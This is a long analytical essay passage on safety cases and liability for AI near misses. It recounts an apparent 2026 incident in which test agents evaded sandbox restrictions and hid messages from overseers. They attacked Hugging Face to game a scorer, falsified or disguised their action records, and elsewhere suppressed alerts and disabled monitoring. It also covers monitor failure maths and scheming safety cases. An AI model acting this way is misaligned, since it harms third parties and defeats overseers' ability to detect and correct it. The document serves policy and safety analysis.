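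The regulations came into force in 1993. Existing platforms could keep running while HSE assessed their cases, but after November 1995 it would be an offence to operate without an approved case, as HSE's Hudson explained in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*. HSE received well over 200 cases early in the transition, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*.

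The evidence that the regime reduced harm is thin. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) drew on five studies, but HSE published it in the year the transition ended, far too early to detect an effect on disasters as rare as Piper Alpha. In 1996 the government added a requirement that an independent, competent person verify each installation's safety-critical parts. Researchers later tried to measure the benefit of this requirement in HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, but they had to compare verification with a hypothetical continuation of the older certificate system.

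An academic assessment, *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, calls the regulations a major step in the right direction but finds gaps in them. Lloyd's List's *HSE sounds alarm over UK offshore rig safety standards* reports that, nineteen years after Piper Alpha, a three-year study condemned the standards of North Sea operators. By then every platform needed an accepted safety case. Acceptance therefore did not guarantee that operators looked after their platforms, but the study doesn't show that the cases were useless, since standards might have been worse without them.

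### Four years of work on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the wider causes. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

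Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air pipe. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* traces the danger to design flaws introduced over two decades: a pipe carrying hot air from the engines in the original 1969 design, more hot pipework added in 1979, and a permanent system for refuelling in the air added in 1989. Someone looking for places where fuel could meet heat had a good chance of finding this one.

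Three organisations were supposed to check the Nimrod's safety. BAE Systems, the contractor, did most of the work on the safety case. The MOD team that managed the Nimrod fleet was the customer, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books.

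BAE had to list the aircraft's hazards, classify each by severity and likelihood, and close it once there was evidence that it was under control. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was among them. Many entries contained little more than a recommendation for further work.

BAE did not tell its customer how much work it had left undone. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, this gave the MOD team and QinetiQ a false sense of security. BAE's reports did include the open hazards, but Haddon-Cave found that neither the MOD team nor QinetiQ had read the reports properly. The MOD team signed off the work with QinetiQ's support, then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated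 the fire risk as "Tolerable".

BAE responded to the review by saying that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be true of the exact source of the fuel, but it is a poor defence of the safety case, which had left the hazard unresolved whatever happened on XV230.

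### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined the whole exercise. Almost everyone involved made this assumption because the aircraft had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed.

Thirty years without a catastrophic fire were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. A fleet with a 2 percent chance of such a fire each year has about a 55 percent chance of going 30 years without one. The Nimrods had also changed over that time. They got permanent equipment for refuelling in the air only after the first two decades, and their parts were getting older.

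### Why nobody needed to find the danger

The Nimrods kept flying while BAE wrote the safety case, so an unfinished analysis did not keep them on the ground. If the MOD had been required to ground the fleet until someone closed every serious hazard, the open hazards would have become its most urgent problem. As it was, finding a new danger would have created a problem for the MOD, which would have had to pay for repairs or take aircraft out of service.

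The MOD had little money or attention to spare. Its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20 percent in five years, according to *The Nimrod Review*. A team that examined the Nimrod's airworthiness in 1998 had already warned of low staffing and declining experience. Managers could easily measure savings and completed documents but not how hard anyone had searched for dangers, the imbalance Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

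As a contractor, BAE had to deliver a report that its customer would accept. Closing another hazard meant more work, and drawing attention to the open ones might have kept the customer from accepting the report. QinetiQ could have corrected this, but it never clarified its role and had nothing to gain by finding a fault.

Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". In a speech to the nuclear industry, he listed symptoms including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the equipment, and audits that checked only the process (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Cullen had already made a similar complaint in his inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes him as writing that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

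### From safety cases to risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name would prompt authors to ask what might destroy the aircraft instead of why it is safe. He also wanted the documents to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on paperwork. "Home-grown" matters most for incentives, because people who have to fly or repair an aircraft have more reason than a contractor to look for its faults.

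Spending more on a safety case does not necessarily help. Human Factors 101 reports that a second Nimrod safety case cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees, roughly seven times the cost of the first.

According to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009) on the *Nimrod Review*, the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. It promised a new approach to safety cases and an independent military airworthiness authority. It also promised "duty holders", named people who would be responsible for the safety of particular aircraft and so couldn't easily assume that somebody else had read the report.

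### Building a case for an AI model

Anthropic has adopted a definition of safety cases from Britain's AI Safety Institute and published sketches of what they might look like for advanced models. A safety case consists of a claim the developer wants others to believe, evidence for that claim, and an argument for why the evidence is enough.

Suppose a developer is training a model to work as an agent and wants to continue for another month. Its main claim is that the model will not reach the internet and damage other people's computers. The model works in a sealed computing environment, called a sandbox, and another system monitors what it does. The main claim depends on three smaller ones.

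| Claim | Evidence | What a critic might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot leave the sandbox | Strong models and human experts spent two weeks trying to escape and failed | Will the model become more capable than the attackers during the month? |
| The monitor would notice an escape | It caught 98 of 100 staged escapes | Did the staged escapes resemble what this model would do? |
| Staff would stop the run in time | They did so within four minutes in every drill | Did anyone hold a drill at 3 a.m.? |

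The argument is that an escape causes damage only if the sandbox fails and then either the monitor or the staff fail too. Suppose 1 escape attempt in 100 gets through the sandbox, and the monitor misses 2 escapes in 100. If the staff always respond in time, the chance that an attempt goes unstopped appears to be

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

But this assumes that the two failures are unrelated. If one successful escape in ten also disables the monitor, the chance becomes

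0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.00118, or about 1 in 850

The risk is nearly six times higher, although every figure in the table is still correct. A reviewer who checked each claim separately would miss this.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

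Claims can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. Apollo Research, one of the evaluators now working inside OpenAI, is testing four claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger known as thezvi, lists them:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion
- strong evaluations do not elicit subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
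- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

If the last claim is false, the third has little support, because a clean record might only mean that nobody noticed the attempts. The second claim is weaker if models recognise the evaluations as tests.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI had taken up safety cases before Apollo began this work. In September 2026 it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

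The guidelines address several of the Nimrod's problems. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, they include these steps:

- Another team member writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Several senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
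- The leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case, which counts in that person's performance review.
- If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how OpenAI uses or sells the finished model. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. In November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its processes now included safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to public release. It admitted that the new requirements slowed its releases. The MOD never faced such delays with the Nimrod, and the delays give OpenAI's researchers a practical reason to resolve problems early.

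It also gives them a reason to write a persuasive document quickly. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October that the problem was the company's culture, not a missing rule. He said rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Haddon-Cave likewise blamed the loss of XV230 on leadership, culture and priorities, although the ministry had many rules.

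### Outsiders read a safety case

Google DeepMind opened its argument to outside scrutiny by publishing a safety case for the claim that a model lacked the abilities it would need for scheming, which means secretly working against its developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the safety case as an example to practise on but finds gaps that are important given how much depends on a decision to deploy such a model. It attributes the gaps to the state of the field rather than to any particular carelessness at DeepMind.

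*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also argues that AI researchers need to rethink how they build safety cases, and it points to the lack of formal peer review. Britain's older industries can help with method, but engineers understand how oil platforms catch fire better than researchers understand how AI models deceive people. A well-structured argument can make it easier to see what researchers don't know, but they still need to do the research to find out.

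The DeepMind reviewers worried that public criticism might discourage developers from sharing their safety cases. This is a fair concern while publication is voluntary, because a developer that publishes a careful case and has its faults listed may look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. A legal duty to submit safety cases would remove the rival's advantage, and the regulator could still keep dangerous details secret.

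### Would critics, vetoes and reopened cases have saved the Nimrod?

The Nimrod safety case already had a critic in QinetiQ, but a critic also needs a reason to find flaws. Suppose a critic on a flat fee suspects a serious flaw but would have to spend $50,000 to prove it. The critic loses money by looking. With a reward of $500,000 for each serious flaw, looking pays if the chance of finding one is above 10 percent. Someone other than the developer has to decide what counts as serious, or the developer will save money by calling everything minor. The reward should also increase with severity, since otherwise critics will look for whatever is easiest to prove.

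Under OpenAI's guidelines, the person who writes the dissent works for the company. OpenAI has since dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, the next employee who has to write a dissent will probably think about the dismissals, and would have more to lose than an outside critic with a guaranteed fee.

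The power to refuse was not enough to save the Nimrod either. The MOD team could have rejected BAE's work, but it did not read it carefully and had no wish to find a problem. OpenAI's veto holders are better placed, because they have the expertise and a refusal stops the run. The company has also shown that it can refuse, by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in internal tests. But all the veto holders work for a company that gains from going ahead, and each may assume that another has checked the details, much as the MOD team and QinetiQ relied on each other.

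HSE was in a stronger position because it did not profit from the oil and because, after 1995, operating without its acceptance was a crime. A regulator for AI could have the same independence, but it would need specialists who can judge a safety case that, by Anthropic's estimate, could easily be hundreds of pages long. It would also need the access to non-public information that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends for outside auditors.

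The best argument for reopening a safety case after each incident comes from another Nimrod, XV227. One of the aircraft's hot-air pipes burst in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call. If the burst had automatically reopened every hazard involving those pipes, and grounded the aircraft until someone resolved them, the MOD would have had to examine the right part of the aircraft almost two years before XV230 caught fire.

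OpenAI's plan to pause runs when a safety case no longer holds comes close to this. Much depends on which events would trigger a pause. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argues that an attempt by a model should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. That would be a sensible trigger, because a blocked escape still contradicts a claim that the model would not try to escape.

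But if every incident stops training, the people running the training have a reason not to record incidents. At $5 million a day, a ten-day review costs the developer $50 million, and an engineer can avoid that cost by describing an escape attempt as a software bug. OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents do, which would make it harder to lose the evidence. Somebody outside the training team would still have to read the records and decide whether to reopen the case.

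## The Hugging Face attack: what a near miss costs a developer

How much a developer changes after an incident depends partly on what the incident costs it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The attack was a near miss because it did limited damage but showed how similar agents could do far more. It also exposed a gap in the law. Hugging Face can seek compensation for its losses, but nobody can claim damages for the harm the agents might have done by attacking a hospital or power grid instead.

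### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI wanted each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents could reach an internal service for installing software, and during training in May some of them had begun leaving each other messages there. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams noticed the messages, and some forbidden internet access, in late May.

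On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. A week later, traffic from the agents crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages and a new way onto the internet.

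The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. The attack lasted about two and a half days, during which they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

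The agents were trying to pass their test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject codes obtained this way, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's analysis, describes the attack as a search for the answers. Either way, the attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how a code was obtained.

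Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Hugging Face later said that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests.

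OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It would probably have prevented this, but OpenAI had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI had also left off the instructions and controls that ChatGPT customers get. When it tried them later, they reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A developer that wants to know the most a model can do has to stop it from refusing, which is a good reason to leave off some safeguards. That reason doesn't apply to the monitor, because software that only reads a model's reasoning would not lower the model's score.

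### What OpenAI changed before any judgment

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and safety work. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, it now requires monitoring in every training run and test where the model can use tools. It is also changing how it trains models, to reward them for recognising an impossible task and stopping. The company says these measures have meant significant cost and delay to its research.

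No court had ordered these changes, but OpenAI had its own reasons to make them. The agents had also taken control of one of its research clusters, and a developer that can't keep its own systems secure can't do much research. The company was also preparing to release Astra, a model with stronger hacking abilities, and attorneys general were likely to take an interest. It's unclear how much each reason contributed, but the changes show that a near miss can place a heavy burden on a developer even when the law imposes no penalty.

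The changes did not work perfectly. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 20 September, according to California's complaint, an agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

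### What California alleges

The state's lawsuit of 16 November relies on the two older laws described earlier, on unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has tested its allegations. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In its nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any value unsafe testing has for society.

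California's complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", as quoted in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. Not all of the 80 were attacks on outsiders, and some may have been trivial, but the complaint names other affected organisations, including the Wikimedia Foundation, the software library RubyGems and Australian government websites.

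OpenAI objected that every major laboratory faces the same challenge, and pointed to its published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The objection is at least partly true, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have.

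### Eighty violations at $2,500

If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the $2,500 penalties that the state is seeking would come to

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

for each defendant. The state has named two, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company, so the total would be $400,000. But nobody has decided how to count the violations, and the method makes a large difference.

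| What a court might count as a violation | Number | Penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control admitted to the state | 80 | $200,000 |
| An agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million |
| An action in Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack | 17,600 | $44 million |

Penalties for misleading statements could add up even faster. In a case about pelvic implants, California courts counted each of Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing materials separately and imposed a penalty of about $302 million.

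A court order could cost OpenAI more than any figure in the table. If a delay costs a developer $5 million a day, an order that stops testing for four weeks while the developer installs better monitoring costs it $140 million, or 700 times the $200,000. An order can also require the safeguard itself. But the judge then has to choose the safeguards, with no more expertise than a legislature has and much less time.

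The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. Suppose a developer earns an extra $50 million by skipping a safeguard and releasing a model early. A $200,000 penalty would leave it $49.8 million ahead, while surrendering the profit would remove the entire gain. This remedy is less effective if the developer might escape detection. If it is caught half the time and only has to give back its gains, it still comes out $25 million ahead on average. The remedy would also be hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. The model that did most of the damage was never for sale, so the state would have to show that weak testing helped OpenAI earn money from something else.

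Other plaintiffs have asked for much broader orders. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless a third party has approved its safeguards, and that motion is still pending, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The nonprofit groups want to stop all five companies from building anything more capable than their best current model. A judge who agreed would be setting national AI policy from a state court, which most judges will be reluctant to do. As in California's lawsuit, the judge in these cases can stop the activity or let it continue, but can't charge the developer for the risk it created in a near miss.

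### Gabriel Weil's proposal

Weil, the law professor whose case for strict liability appears in the first section, has proposed that developers in near-miss cases pay punitive damages for the larger harm they risked, on top of compensation. US courts normally award punitive damages only for behaviour that is malicious or close to it. Weil would drop that requirement because he wants developers to pay for risk, and a developer with good intentions can still create a great deal of it.

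One of his examples is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some of them become seriously ill. The patients can sue for their injuries, and ordinary damages cover only that harm. But the case also shows that the developer has built a system that will deceive and coerce people to reach a goal, and a more capable system with the same flaw and a larger goal might do much more harm.

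The size of the award follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is

0.000001 × $10 trillion = $10 million

No developer could pay $10 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit after the disaster would have little effect on its decisions. Now suppose the same model also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss with a victim who can sue. To make the developer bear the $10 million in advance, each near miss has to carry

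$10 million / 0.01 = $1 billion

on top of the victim's compensation. A developer that can eliminate both risks for less than $10 million will now save money by doing so. A large one could also pay the $1 billion, which is the main attraction of the scheme. It collects for an unpayable disaster through smaller bills that arrive while the company still exists and the public is still there to receive the money.

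### Closing one route or fixing the cause

OpenAI's repairs in early July show why the award needs adjusting. The company closed the routes its agents had been using, and the agents found new ones almost immediately. If the law charged a developer $1 billion every time its agents attacked someone through a particular piece of software, the developer could avoid the charge by removing that software, without making its agents any less likely to attack by other means.

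Weil would therefore weight the damages by how much preventing the small harm also prevents the large one. Suppose the model in the example has two kinds of near miss, each with a 1 in 100 chance.

| Near miss | Cheapest way to halve its chance | Effect on the chance of disaster | Weighted damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack another company's computers | Train agents to stop when a task is impossible | Falls by 50 percent | $1 billion |
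| An agent buys things its user didn't ask for | Ask the user to confirm each purchase | Falls by 1 percent | $20 million |

Halving the chance of an attack saves the developer half a percent of $1 billion, or $5 million, which equals the reduction in expected harm from a disaster. Halving the chance of unwanted purchases saves it half a percent of $20 million, or $100,000, which also equals the benefit to everyone else. If both near misses cost the developer $1 billion, it would gain as much from adding a confirmation button as from retraining its agents, although the retraining is worth fifty times as much to the public. It would presumably choose the button, which is cheaper.

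The weight for the Hugging Face attack would be hard to agree on. OpenAI could have prevented the attack by switching on its monitor, and monitoring should also help against far worse attacks as long as models write down what they intend to do. But according to the Associated Press, the company reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A lawyer for the state would argue for a high weight because OpenAI should have trained the models not to attack. OpenAI's lawyers would say that the attack happened because the monitor was off, so it is little evidence about a catastrophe.

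### Would developers hide small incidents?

If a small incident could cost a developer $1 billion, the developer would have a strong reason to hide it. Even without that threat, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of its incidents, if California's figures are right. KPBS reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

Outside investigators worry about this too. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder. Its own investigation at OpenAI was voluntary, and the company could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they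 stand by their conclusions. A developer would be less likely to invite outside investigators if their findings could be used as evidence for a $1 billion claim.

The proposal gives some protection against concealment because it applies only when a near miss injures someone who can sue, and such victims may discover the harm themselves, as Hugging Face did. If an escape goes no further than the company's own network, an engineer can record it without creating a claim. Strict liability may even make honest records safer to keep than negligence does. A note that staff saw the warning and carried on helps to prove a victim's case under negligence, but under strict liability the developer owes compensation anyway and so has less to gain by destroying the note.

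This protection is weaker when the victim can't tell where an attack came from. Suppose a developer would owe $1 billion in damages for an attack, but thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that anyone will trace it to them. The developer expects to lose $400 million by staying quiet and $1 billion by coming forward. The law could reduce the damages to less than $400 million for developers that report promptly, but that would also weaken their reason to prevent the attack. Or it could raise the damages above $2.5 billion for developers that hide an attack, but that would only deter companies that could pay that much. The law probably needs some of both, along with rewards for employees who report attacks their managers would rather hide.

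### Can a court estimate the odds?

Every figure in the $1 billion calculation was invented, and a real court would need a source for its figures. The alleged 80 incidents show how much the result could vary. If a developer expects 80 near misses instead of a 1 in 100 chance of one, and the expected loss from disaster is still $10 million, the liability for each near miss should be only $125,000. But 80 losses of control would also suggest that the chance of disaster is higher than one in a million. If it is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $10 billion and the liability for each near miss should be $125 million.

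Expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. Plaintiffs would quote the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, suggested in 2025 that AI development had a 25 percent chance of leading to disastrous outcomes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. That estimate concerns AI as a whole, so it wouldn't help a jury much in assessing a particular test in July.

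Defenders of the proposal can reply that a regulator also has to guess the odds when it sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities, usually before anything has gone wrong. A court can at least examine logs and hear witnesses from a real incident. Current law also amounts to an estimate, because awarding nothing for the larger harm treats its probability as zero. A rough estimate may be better than zero, provided the errors aren't so large that developers abandon useful work or treat the awards as random.

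The US Constitution might be a bigger obstacle to Weil's proposal than the arithmetic. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If Hugging Face's losses were $5 million, nine times that would be $45 million, far less than $1 billion. But in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, and the main opinion took account of the harm the defendant's scheme could have done. Weil's proposal would require courts to follow *TXO* and apply it to harm much less likely than any the Court considered in that case.

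A legislature could make the awards more predictable for developers and insurers by fixing a sum for each type of incident, such as $200 million whenever a developer's agents break into someone else's systems. However, developers would then concentrate on the types of incident listed in the law.

### Disasters that give no warning

Weil admits that his approach works badly if warnings are rare, though there have been many in 2026. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack made little effort to hide from OpenAI's staff. They left tens of thousands of messages on an internal service, where anyone who looked could have found them. A more capable system might behave well until it could succeed at something much larger, so there would be no earlier victim who could sue the developer.

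There were already signs of concealment in July. Wijk and colleagues report that agents extensively researched how to falsify or delete the records of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to read them. In about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones. This concealment was small in scale and aimed at the scorer, but the same techniques could make a near miss harder to discover or trace to a developer.

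If half the expected loss in the earlier example came from disasters that give no warning, near-miss damages would cover $5 million of the $10 million, and the public would bear the rest. Weil would rely on compulsory insurance for such disasters, since an insurer has to set a price before anything happens.

### Would negligence be enough?

The Hugging Face attack gives some support to Ramakrishnan's case for negligence, and to the view he shares with van der Merwe and Anderljung that regulation should cover what negligence law does not. Staff had seen the message board in May, an alert had identified it in June, and a working monitor was switched off. A jury could find that careless under existing law.

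California also bars developers from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the developer's conduct caused the loss.

Negligence law is less useful when a developer has done what its competitors do. OpenAI's statement that every major laboratory faces the same challenge is a public-relations argument, but it could become a legal one, because courts consider industry practice. Courts can still find a common practice negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs carried them. The judges could see that a radio was cheap and would have worked. In AI safety, a judge often won't be able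 to identify a comparable precaution. The developer may not know of one either, but strict liability gives it a reason to look.

Even if Hugging Face were certain to win a negligence suit, OpenAI would not have to pay for the risk. If Hugging Face lost $5 million, it would recover $5 million, compared with $1 billion in Weil's calculation. But a legislature could combine negligence with near-miss damages, because the standard of care and the size of the damages are separate choices. Careless developers would then pay for the disaster they had risked, while careful ones would not owe $1 billion for an accident that nobody knew how to prevent. This combination would be easier to pass than Weil's full proposal and easier to defend in court. However, like negligence rules in general, it would give developers little reason to look for new precautions.

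### A vetoed bill that would have priced some near misses

California came close to penalizing near misses in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, meaning mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty for a violation that created an imminent threat to public safety, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for later ones.

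Those amounts would have grown with the size of the model, which is a crude measure of how much harm it could do. But many of the bill's duties did not apply while a developer was only training or evaluating a model, so they might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size without considering whether they were used in risky settings. SB 53, which followed a year later, set a flat maximum penalty of $1 million.

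### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union has chosen a more limited form of strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software and AI. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, or if the company refuses to hand over evidence, a court can presume part of the case in the victim's favour. That would help people who suspect a model harmed them but can't examine how it works.

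The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, and it doesn't cover property used exclusively for work. The model that led the attack was also an internal prototype that OpenAI had never put on the market. In most member states, a developer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence weakens the main advantage of strict liability, because it excuses developers from liability for dangers they could find only through new research. The directive also provides only compensation, so after a near miss a developer would pay at most for the damage done.

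### Bills that would widen or limit liability in the US

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. Senators Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let victims, states and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Senator Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish technical documents about the model and its limitations.

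The RISE Act assumes that a doctor is better placed than a developer to check advice about a particular patient, which is often true. But its protection depends on publishing documents, which a developer could do in full without making its model any more accurate. Developers would remain liable for recklessness and deliberate misconduct, which would cover the worst cases. Neither bill would have made a developer pay for a disaster it risked but didn't cause. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

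A state bill came closer to Weil's version of strict liability. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025, would have made developers of the largest models liable to non-users whenever a model did something that would be negligent or criminal if a human did it. Breaking into a company's servers with stolen passwords would plainly qualify. Under the bill, Hugging Face would not have had to show that OpenAI ignored a warning or left a monitor off, but it would still have recovered only what it had lost.

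## Texas oil wells and cyber policies: when insurance reduces harm and when it does not

Compulsory insurance could make an AI developer pay in advance even for disasters that come without warning. But being insured against losses can also make a developer less careful. Oil drillers in Texas caused less pollution after the state made all of them buy a financial guarantee. Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, seems to have done much less to improve its customers' security.

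### How insurance can make a company safer or more careless

Suppose a small driller has $100,000 in assets and a 2 percent chance each year of a spill that would cost $1 million to clean up. A safety valve costing $5,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $10,000 in damage a year. The valve is well worth having, but whether the driller buys it depends on the insurance.

| The driller's position | What the valve saves the driller each year |
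|---|---|
| No insurance | $1,000 |
| Full insurance at a fixed premium | Nothing |
| Full insurance at a premium that reflects the risk | $10,000 |

An uninsured driller can lose only its $100,000, so a valve that cuts the risk by one percentage point saves it $1,000 on average. Insurance at a fixed premium removes that incentive. This weaker motive to take care when someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard. An insured driller buys the valve only if the insurer checks for it and lowers the premium.

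Insurers have other ways to limit moral hazard. They can make the client pay the first part of any loss, inspect its equipment, require certain precautions, or refuse to pay a claim if the client broke the terms. They can also refuse to insure a client. Refusal is most effective where insurance is compulsory, because a driller that can't find an insurer has to stop drilling.

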